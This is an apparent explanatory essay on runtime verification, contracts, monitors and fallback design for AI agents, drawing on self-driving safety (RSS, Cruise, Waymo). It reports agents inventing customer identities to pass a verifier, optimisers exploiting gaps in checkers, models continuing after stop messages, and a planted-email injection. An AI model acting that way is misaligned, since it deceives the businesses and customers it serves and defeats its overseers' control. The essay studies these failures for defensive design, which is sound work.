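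Finally, the agent's duties must not conflict. Several limits of the form "delete no more than this" are easy to combine, because obeying the strictest satisfies them all. But duties can conflict when a customer exercises a legal right to have data erased from a backup the agent must keep. As at a junction, somebody has to decide in advance which duty takes priority, or find a procedure that respects both. For example, the agent could make and test new backups without the customer's data before it deletes the old ones.

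Even then, the pairwise method works only if every harm can be traced to a pair of agents. Collisions meet this condition because each one involves two road users who are too close. But two agents may each check the balance of a shared account, find enough money and together overdraw it. With more agents, the account may be overdrawn even though no two of them withdrew more than the balance.

### Proofs for one agent under a contract

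Several recent projects try to provide such guarantees through contracts, which state what an agent may assume and what it must deliver. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to the sequence of software tools an agent uses. In its refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. Under the standard definition, the agent satisfies the contract whatever it does if the assumption is false, so someone must check the policy service separately.

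*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) comes closest to the RSS proof for a single car. Before each tool call, the agent must prove that the call will keep the contract's conditions true, whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit at most €2,000 and may send a family's passport only to the consulate. If a planted email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent can't produce a valid proof, so the Airlock doesn't run the call.

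The conditions provably hold at every instant, even if the agent is malicious, and the proof assistant Lean has checked a version of the proofs. The argument is again by induction, since the contract starts true and every permitted call keeps it true. It depends on accurate models of the tools and on an Airlock that the agent cannot bypass, but it assumes nothing about the agent.

They also had to account for changes between calls, because a metered service keeps charging while the agent is thinking. Their solution is to keep some of the budget in reserve and intervene before the charges use it up. The reserve works like following distance, covering what may happen before the system can respond.

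Another of their theorems shows when separately proved parts remain safe together. A payment module and a booking module can each keep their own proof if they have separate states and neither module changes the other in a way that the affected module's proof doesn't allow for. For example, a hotel may charge an earlier payment while the agent is making a new booking, so the payment proof must allow for charges during a booking. The theorem doesn't cover resources the modules share, for which Ciliberto and colleagues point to more general methods. Their framework covers only one agent under one contract.

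### Proofs for several agents at once

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a result for groups of agents. It begins with an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent must be safe whatever the other does, neither may ever choose 1. But if the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can choose either. RSS becomes more useful in the same way. A driver can follow at 43 metres instead of 68 because the driver in front must not brake harder than 8 m/s².

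Promises like these can become circular, with each agent safe only because the others are. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking all the promises together. Their software starts with every state in a model of the environment and removes any state in which a promise is already broken. It also removes any state from which the agents cannot be given separate lists of permitted actions that keep them within the remaining states. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states form an invariant, which the RSS researchers had to find by hand.

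Their theorem says that the group stays safe forever if three conditions hold:

- The promises together imply the safety rule for the whole group.
- The group starts in one of the remaining states.
- Every agent chooses only from its own permitted list.

To use the lists without a central controller, each agent must also be able to work out its own list from what it observes.

The method was tested in six simulated environments. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner can enter safely only because the others have promised to stay where they are. In three of the six environments, including this one, no set of permissions could satisfy the chosen safety rule without such promises.

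Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, use contracts to guarantee that a team reaches its target probability of finishing a task if each agent completes its part with the required probability. This relies on every agent having an idle mode in which it doesn't interfere with the others. Agents have such a mode in the paper's main example, where they move like chess pieces and can share a square, but a car stopped on a single-lane road blocks the traffic behind it.

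Both methods suit a known team in an environment that someone has modelled in advance. RSS can handle any number of cars because it considers them in pairs, and drivers don't have to know who else will be on the road. AI agents from different companies would need something similar to deal with one another safely online. Delgrange's *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) lists guarantees about joint behaviour in such open systems as a future research goal. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no general method for combining proofs about individual agents into a proof about any arrangement of them. They point out that examining each agent separately will not reveal failures that exist only between agents, such as collusion or one agent trusting another too readily.

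## Letting a learned system act inside the checked limits

RSS limits what a car may do but leaves many decisions open. A car that must brake at 4 to 8 m/s² still has to pick a rate, and its software also has to decide when to overtake and whom to let in. Traffic produces too many situations for engineers to write rules for all of these decisions by hand. A learned system handles variety better, but nobody can prove much about a large neural network.

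One solution is to have a learned system propose each action and a much simpler program check it before it takes effect. The learned system chooses the best-scoring action among those that pass the check. The safety proof then has to cover only the checker, so engineers can retrain the learned system every week without redoing the proof.

### Why a penalty for crashing is not enough

Mobileye's researchers arrived at this design a year before they published RSS. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) is about teaching a car to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher average reward. The paper shows that subtracting a large penalty for each crash, the obvious way to make such a system safe, works badly when crashes have to be extremely rare.

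Their example is a car learning to overtake. An attempt without a crash earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well it goes, and a crash earns −r. If the car crashes with probability p, crashes lower its average reward by p × r. If the penalty is 1,000 and a reckless style of driving crashes once in a million attempts, crashes lower the average reward by only 0.001. The reckless style then earns a higher average reward if it completes even slightly more overtakes. To keep the crash rate down to p, the penalty has to be well above 1/p. A rate of one in a billion requires a penalty of more than a billion.

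Such a large penalty makes learning very noisy. The variance of the reward, a measure of how widely it scatters around its average, is roughly pr². With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10⁹, the variance is about 10⁹, even though almost every attempt earns between −1 and 1. Estimating the average reward to within about 0.1 would take around 100 billion attempts. Learning also requires estimating how that average changes as the method adjusts the network, which is even harder.

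A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only moves the noise into the estimate of the baseline. They also point out that a car with a crash probability of p crashes on average once in every 1/p attempts. If p is one in a billion, a method that learns only from such attempts needs about a billion of them. A simulator could avoid this limit by staging dangerous situations more often than they really occur, but the result would depend on how realistic the staged situations were.

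The researchers concluded that safety should be a hard constraint outside the learning process, and split the driving software in two. The learned part produces "Desires", which consist of a target speed, a position across the lanes and a label marking each nearby car as one to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of.

The other part is an ordinary planning program. It uses the desires to score paths for the next second and picks the best one that satisfies constraints, such as staying on the road and not coming close to where another car is likely to be at about the same time. If the network's desires favour pushing into a gap that is too small, the planner rejects every path that does so. The reward no longer needs an enormous penalty for crashes, and the network can learn about comfort and progress from ordinary driving.

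Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many have to cross over. The network first imitated human drivers and then practised in a simulator against other learned drivers. The researchers call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, because it relied on proprietary software and data. They also report no crash rate, so the paper's lasting contribution is its argument for the design.

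The constraint was still weak. It used only one predicted path for each other car, so a driver who braked harder than predicted could cause a crash that the planner had not ruled out. RSS later supplied a better constraint, which holds for every behaviour within stated limits.

### The same design in proposals for AI

In Manheim's self-driving car, simple, proven code restricts what a neural network can do. Dalrymple and colleagues extend this pattern to AI in general by requiring a system's outputs to pass a verifier before anyone relies on them. ARIA's original gatekeeper plan was a version of this, and so is the Airlock, which runs an agent's tool call only if it comes with a proof.

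An advantage of this design is that the optimiser can be far too capable for anyone to analyse, provided that checking an answer is much easier than finding it. This is clearly true of following distance, where the checker compares two numbers, and it is true of many mathematical proofs. It is much less clear for a business plan, because judging whether the plan will harm anyone may take as much knowledge as writing it.

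### Rules that stop an agent before it acts

Several research groups have built runtime enforcement tools for language model agents. These tools check each action when the agent proposes it and block or change any action that breaks a rule.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simple language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The software can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider. The checks take milliseconds.

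The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran code, and they gave it 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. In the other 23, the agent tried to run 364 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 91 per cent. Most of the programs the rules missed were in one category, code that leaks secrets indirectly, where they flagged only 3 of 25. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 to run because they were harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

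The next agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without AgentSpec, it carried out 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in the worst of ten hazard categories. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any category, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule stops the robot from pouring water onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. If the rule's author leaves out something that may get wet, the robot stops unnecessarily. That is safer than using a list of forbidden objects, because the robot could then soak a laptop that the author forgot to list.

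For driving, Wang and colleagues used Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, and report full compliance with traffic law in scenarios where the car had previously broken it. One of their example rules increases the following and overtaking distances when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away. With the values used earlier, RSS would require a following distance of about 16 metres at 10 m/s and 43 metres at 20 m/s. AgentSpec enforces whatever distance the user writes, but it does not prove that the distance is long enough.

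Another limitation is that the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The scores show that the rules work as intended, but not how many dangers the researchers would miss in a new setting. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code and kept the car within the law in five of eight scenarios.

### Predicting trouble before a rule is broken

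Some dangers build up through steps that each look harmless. A household robot might turn on the stove and then leave the kitchen to collect a parcel. If the rule is that it must not leave the stove on unattended for more than ten minutes, a monitor that reacts only after the robot breaks the rule is too late.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk in advance. It reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recordings of earlier runs, it learns how often each combination of facts leads to each of the others. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses this model to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen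 threshold.

In simulated driving with a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned of every violation and raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, so the earliest left plenty of time to slow down, but the latest came too late to be useful. At a threshold of 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also flagged every safe scenario.

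In the household tests, safety and task completion depended heavily on the response to a warning. Without a monitor, 40.6 per cent of runs were unsafe, and the robot completed 59.4 per cent of its tasks. Stopping the robot whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6 per cent, but completion fell to 10.4 per cent. When ProbGuard instead sent the language model a risk warning and let it revise its plan, 14.1 per cent of runs were unsafe and completion was 47.7 per cent.

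ProbGuard has a mathematical bound on its estimation error, but only if it learns from enough runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. They used 30 for each, so their results are experimental and the bound does not cover them. The bound also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next. If the robot behaves differently after an interruption and no fact records the interruption, the estimate may be wrong however many runs ProbGuard learns from.

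### Enforcing the order of actions

Many rules for agents concern order, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening their records. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C to enforce these rules. It works like this:

1. As the language model writes a tool call, Agent-C reads the name of the tool and the details passed to it.
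2. It looks up any facts that the rules depend on, such as which customer owns an order.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, tests whether the agent could still satisfy the rules after making this call.
4. If it could not, Agent-C has the model write a different call.
5. If the model fails too many times, Agent-C issues an error message, which changes nothing in the outside world.

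Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks the written rules. Their proof is by induction, as in RSS, and makes no assumption about how the language model behaves. It does assume that nothing else changes the relevant data in the meantime.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a company policy. The tests also included 34 new tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. With Agent-C, every model tested followed the rules in every task. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks with a hostile customer.

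Agent-C also raised the share of ordinary retail tasks that agents completed within the rules, from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B, an open model, and from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After rejecting a call, Agent-C gives the model another chance to make an acceptable one, whereas an agent without a checker breaks the rule and fails the task. But tasks with Qwen3-32B took 44 per cent longer with Agent-C.

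Kamath and colleagues ran AgentSpec on the same benchmark for comparison, and agents using it followed the policy in 82 per cent of tasks on average. Agent-C usually completed more tasks too, but on the airline tasks Qwen3-32B completed 38.7 per cent within the rules using AgentSpec and 35.8 per cent using Agent-C.

### Why blocking unsafe actions may not produce safe results

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used the same benchmark and got a much worse result. In one setting, their verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of the actions that broke the policy. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule.

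The researchers compared an ordinary agent with two versions that had a verifier, one of which gave the verifier the policy's rules. The same language model did the planning, acting and verifying. They ran 2,970 episodes and audited each one for broken rules. When the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last version of the action through, which happened in only 28 episodes. The table compares the ordinary agent with the version whose verifier had the policy's rules.

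| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in their review. They say the agents looked for other unsafe routes once the verifier had blocked the direct one, and they list the finding as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion. The original figures don't support this reading. Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with one. The agents also took other unsafe routes when nothing blocked the direct one.

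The most common of these routes was to invent a customer's details. In one retail episode without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the shop's system accepted these details, and the agent finished the task. Such invented details appeared in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

The verifier stopped many forbidden actions but still let this happen, probably because its instructions told it to approve every search for a customer's identity. The agent has to search before it can identify anyone. The audit, however, counted a search with invented details as a violation. The verifier's rule therefore allowed the agents' most common shortcut, even though it broke the rule the researchers cared about.

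Blocking alone seems to have reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed 21.3 per cent of tasks, safely or not, when they met no rejections or technical errors, 18.7 per cent when they met only rejections, and 7.7 per cent when they met both. The verifier also multiplied the amount of text that the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8. Sah and colleagues call this increase the "verifier tax", while Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely.

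Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents may perform badly after a rejection because they rarely encountered one in training, so each mistake leads them further into unfamiliar situations. They say no study has tested this. Longer conversations would probably not have solved the problem, because when Sah and colleagues raised the turn limit in retail tasks, completion levelled off at about 5 per cent.

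### Why the two studies disagree

Model size is probably not the main reason that Agent-C and the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study got different results on the same set of tasks. Sah and colleagues tested models with 9 and 20 billion parameters, both far weaker than today's leading models, but Agent-C helped an even smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, complete 42 per cent of retail tasks within the rules.

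Agent-C checks an order's owner by looking it up in the shop's database, while Sah and colleagues' verifier was a language model that had to judge from text whether an action was allowed. The studies also defined violations differently. Agent-C's published rule allows an agent to open an order only if an earlier search by email address found the order's owner, but the customer need not have supplied that address. An agent that guessed the address correctly would comply with the rule, but Sah and colleagues would count the guess as a violation. Nobody has reported how Agent-C would do under their stricter audit.

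Sah and colleagues propose closing this gap with ordinary code that rejects any identifier that has not already appeared in the session. This check would have stopped the search for John Doe. They did not build it, so its effect on how many tasks the agent completes is unknown. After a rejection, the agent might ask the customer again or give up.

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims in the field using GRADE, a system medical researchers use to express confidence in evidence. Seven received the lowest rating, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the verifier tax, ProbGuard's early warnings and the perfect scores of Agent-C and AgentSpec. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings, and the reviewers found no independent replication of the 94 per cent result.

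For Agent-C, the low rating reflects uncertainty about whether the written rules express what the company wants and how many tasks an agent can complete under them in other settings. Agent-C's compliance with those rules follows from a proof, so it doesn't depend on the number of experiments.

### How an optimiser finds the gaps in a rule

Dantas and colleagues connect the verifier tax to Goodhart's law. If "no action was blocked" is used as a proxy for "nobody was harmed", an optimiser that tries to satisfy the first may no longer satisfy the second. A small calculation shows why this can happen even when a checker catches most unsafe actions.

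Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans for completing a task, and 200 of them are unsafe. A checker blocks 94 per cent of the unsafe plans, leaving 12 among the 812 that remain. An agent picking at random would choose an unsafe one about 1.5 per cent of the time. But an optimiser picks the plan with the highest score, so if that plan is one of the 12, it will make an unsafe choice every time, even though the checker blocked the other 188.

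This only happens if the remaining unsafe plans score well, but they often do, because safety steps take time and can fail. For example, asking a customer for an email address takes another turn, and the customer may refuse. An agent can avoid both problems by inventing the address. A rule that makes honest behavior harder without preventing cheating increases the advantage of cheating.

Training makes the problem worse. If a developer rewards an agent for completing tasks while the checker is running, any trick that gets past the checker earns a reward and becomes more common. A more capable agent can also find plans that a weaker one would miss. A checker's success rate with one agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with the next. Sah and colleagues did not train their agents against the verifier, so their study shows that agents used a gap but does not test whether they would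 learn to find one.

### Why driving suffers less from this

A learned driving system will also operate at the edge of its limits. If it is rewarded for arriving sooner, it may learn to follow the car in front at exactly the minimum distance. The RSS proof already covers that distance, so following that closely does not make the system unsafe.

The checker can also monitor everything a car does, because a car acts only through its steering, accelerator and brakes. An agent that can run code can produce the same effect in many ways. One of AgentSpec's checks flags destructive commands such as "rm", which deletes files. But a program can also delete a file through a function with a different name, or overwrite it with blank data. To match RSS's coverage, an agent's checker would have to control access to the files themselves, however the agent tried to delete them.

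Another advantage is that a car's checker gets its facts from sensors. In the John Doe episode, the agent itself supplied the details meant to verify the customer's identity. A car could develop the same weakness if engineers trained one network to both measure distances and plan the route, and rewarded it for short journeys. The network might learn to overestimate gaps, and the checker would then approve manoeuvres that were too close. Engineers can prevent this by training and testing the sensing system separately. The equivalent for an agent is to have the checker take its facts from a database the agent cannot edit.

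Even in driving, an optimiser can exploit whatever the rules leave out. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas showed that, under their version of RSS, a car can facilitate an accident without breaking the rules. A planner rewarded for speed could learn to do this by forcing other drivers to brake hard, and the checker would approve each manoeuvre. Engineers would have to look for such habits in recordings of the car's driving, then add a rule or change the reward.

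## Choosing what the agent does when it reaches the limit

When a checker rejects every action the optimiser proposes, the system still has to do something. A car at 20 m/s will travel another 20 metres in the next second whether or not its software has picked a manoeuvre. Designers therefore need a fallback action. It must be available in every state the system can get into, and its result must be acceptable for as long as the system may have to remain in the resulting state.

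It is best to choose the fallback before setting the limits. RSS derives its safe distance from its fallback, braking, so a car that keeps this distance can always use that fallback, as the induction proof requires. A designer who sets the limits first may permit states from which no fallback works.

Braking suits traffic well. A car can brake at almost any moment without outside help, and braking for one neighbour doesn't prevent it from braking for another. Once stopped, it can usually stay stopped until the danger has passed.

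But the only test of braking in RSS is whether it prevents a collision. RSS has no rule about a person lying under the car or an ambulance stuck behind it. Two incidents in San Francisco show how a fallback can go wrong after the car has stopped.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (about six metres) while trying to pull over (Autoblog, 2023).

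Pulling over was itself a fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software mistook this crash for a side impact, so the car pulled over.

Staying put and moving are each right for some collisions. A car that stays in a fast lane after a minor scrape, for example, may cause a second crash. But to choose between them, the software had to classify the crash correctly within moments. A car that wrongly moves may kill the person underneath it, which is much worse than blocking a lane until someone arrives. The car should therefore move only if it has good evidence that nobody is underneath.

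Cruise paused its driverless fleet and recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles according to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have stayed still in this crash. It estimated that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If only one in a hundred of those collisions were fatal, this flaw alone would still cause fatal accidents more often than the RSS researchers' target of one per thirty billion miles.

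### The Waymo cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car could also ask a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go, and would wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

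The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Not every stop was at a dark signal, so the total overstates the delay from confirmation requests. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative also told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles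 in a "small number of instances".

Waiting for advice is sensible for one uncertain car, but it failed here because all the cars needed the same staff at the same time. Suppose 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes, a delay that testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal.

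In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether pausing in a live traffic lane should count as a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the stable state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. He also notes that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. If the power cut had disabled all wireless communication, the cars could not have received help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage did disrupt mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake or fire.

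Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. Both changes reduce the demand on remote staff, but as Waymo describes them, neither determines what a car should do when nobody answers.

### A backup system that assumes less

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off a safety-critical system, such as the controller of a moving car, may be dangerous. They propose a trustworthy backup that takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The backup has a smaller core specification, so it guarantees less than the main system, but it also relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. A designer can provide several levels of backup, each relying on weaker assumptions than the one before.

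In the Cruise crash, the backup's core specification might have been "do not move if someone may be touching the car or underneath it". A backup following this rule would not need to determine which side of the car had been hit. For Waymo, a backup could drop the assumption that a remote employee will reply promptly. After 30 seconds without an answer, the car might use its own sensors to find a clear route out of the junction, then park. If there is no clear route, it needs another level of backup, which may be to stay put with its hazard lights on and let first responders move it.

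The backup must not rely on whatever has just failed. If the main system and the backup use the same camera software and it misses a pedestrian, neither system will respond to that pedestrian.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time. If it has not passed verification again by the end of that period, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. The time limit makes proofs easier because they need to cover only a short period.

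Their error calculation shows when a time limit helps. In the earlier example, cutting the period from 100 steps to 10 raises the guarantee from about 90 to about 99 per cent. But ten approvals of 10 steps each still give only about 90 per cent overall if they all use the same world model. The time limit improves on this only if each new verification takes account of what has happened since the last one. The designer also has to decide what happens if an approval runs out mid-task.

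### Four fallbacks for an AI agent

When an AI agent reaches the limit, it can refuse the next step, pause, undo its work or hand over to a person. Each of these works only under certain conditions, and no single one is equivalent to a car's brake.

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's customer records to a new database while the website stays up. After it has copied half the records and the website has begun using the new database, the next step fails a safety check.

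| Fallback | Condition it needs | How it could do harm here |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next step | The current state is acceptable | Half the customers can't log in, because their records are not in the new database |
| Pause | The task tolerates delay | New orders keep arriving, and the two databases grow further apart |
| Undo | The agent's actions are reversible | Restoring the old database erases orders placed since the move began |
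| Hand over | A person who understands the task responds in time | It is 3 a.m., and the engineer on call needs an hour to work out what the agent has done |

Refusing works best before the first step, when nothing has changed yet. If the agent refuses halfway through, it leaves the shop with a problem it created.

### Getting an agent to stop

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, specifies what an agent must do to pause safely. It must stop making changes, hold or cancel anything in its queue, save a checkpoint, report its status and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the pause but keeps using its tools fails the test.

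Some models carry on after being told to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested agents that received a message to stop while checking the health of a server. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini continued in all 40 trials, running about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the message when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared in the conversation they always acknowledged it but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of trials.

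These are old models, and newer ones may follow stop messages more reliably. Software outside the model that ended the run as soon as the stop message appeared worked in all 120 trials, across six models, and this result is more likely to hold as models change. A designer who needs a reliable stop should therefore put it outside the model, as with other runtime enforcement.

The health check only read data, so it was safe to stop at any moment, but stopping a database migration partway could leave the database in an unsafe state. Munirathinam's proposed standard lets an agent take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, which an immediate shutdown from outside would prevent. One compromise is to mark safe stopping points in advance and have the outside software end the run at the next one.

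Handing over is also difficult because the agent has to use the person's answer correctly. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents about 60 per cent of the way through a task. When the interruption added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55 per cent of tasks within 30 further actions. The other five completed between 23 and 44 per cent. The study mainly compared these agents with ones that never received the new requirement, so it doesn't show how many failures came from the interruption rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

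An agent that asks a person for help also needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes. A company with 1,000 agents might have enough staff to answer ordinary questions, but a fault in a service that all the agents use could make them all ask at once, as the power cut did with Waymo's cars.

### What rollback can and cannot restore

The most encouraging experiment on undoing an agent's work is in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The software saves both the agent's context (the text the model works from) and the files in its workspace. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint, restore both and try again with a note about what went wrong.

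On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2 per cent of the time without rollback and 87.8 per cent with it. In one task, a smaller model had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were broken on purpose. A wrong setting overwrote the six files, and an agent without rollback could not recreate them exactly. Restarting brought them back but discarded the finished repairs to the library. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake, kept the repairs and completed the task.

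When the researchers restored the agent's context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9 per cent, well below the rate without any rollback. The context no longer matched the files. A partial undo can therefore be worse than none, which matters because most agents' actions affect more than their own files.

AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. The experiment also measured completed tasks rather than harm prevented, and the test software reported to the agent which requirement it had failed. An agent in real use may not discover a mistake until much later.

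*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) states that a system can guarantee to undo an effect only if nothing else can modify the thing it changed and the system can restore the earlier state. Otherwise, the system can withhold the effect until the decision to act is final, or compensate for it afterwards. *Atomix* (2026) describes a tool that holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the agent commits to the whole set of changes.

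Compensation means taking a new action to make up for an old one, such as sending a correction after a wrong email. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that the new action can fail too and may not reverse every consequence. For example, people who read the first email still know what it said after they get the correction.

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it books a courier and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If it books again, two couriers may come, and if it moves on, none may. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) argues that no procedure the agent can follow will fully solve this unless the tool helps, for example by letting the agent look up the status of a request. The agent also can't make irreversible changes through several tools at exactly the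 same time, so a crash between changes may leave a job that it can neither finish nor reverse.

Few agent systems offer even the simpler kinds of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and support for reversing effects such as payments or deletions was even rarer.

### Keeping a way back open

An agent can apply the principle behind RSS's safe distance by taking a step only if a working fallback will still exist afterwards. In the migration, it would keep the website on the old database while it copied the records, and send every new order to both databases. Until the website switched to the new database, the fallback would be to discard the new copy. For a week after the switch, the agent would keep the old database up to date so that it could switch back without losing orders. It would delete the old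 database last, and only with a person's approval.

This uses more storage and takes longer, and some tasks can't be arranged this way. For those tasks, before the irreversible step, the agent has to check that it can deal with whatever might follow.

Robotaxi operators are also learning to act early. Waymo cars were involved in another traffic jam during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Waymo agreed to pause its service in the city before heavy rain and exceptionally high tides arrived, St. Clair reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). A car already in its depot when the streets flood doesn't need to find a safe place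 to stop. Similarly, an agent whose only fallback is to call an engineer should start the migration when that engineer is at work.

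## Checking the guarantee against the real world

The RSS proof applies to a mathematical model in which the software knows the exact gap to the car in front, and that car never brakes harder than a fixed limit. On the road, a camera has to estimate the gap, and a driver may do something the model excludes. Engineers therefore need measurements to show that the model matches the road closely enough for the proof to be useful, because no proof can show this.

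### Which sensing errors can cause a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensing mistake. A car may miss an object, detect a "ghost" that isn't there, misjudge an object's position or speed, or misread its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. Many of these mistakes affect only comfort. If the car misses a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead but detects it a tenth of a second later, the passengers won't notice.

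For comfort, the paper judges a sensing system by the decisions it leads to. The system is good enough if the car nearly always chooses an action almost as good as the one it would have chosen with perfect information. Even a small error in measuring position can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and a vehicle is stopped 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane and the car can't change lanes, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately. If the vehicle is beside the road, the car needn't brake hard. The two positions may be only five metres apart, about 3 per cent of the distance. The paper therefore measures sideways position relative to the lane.

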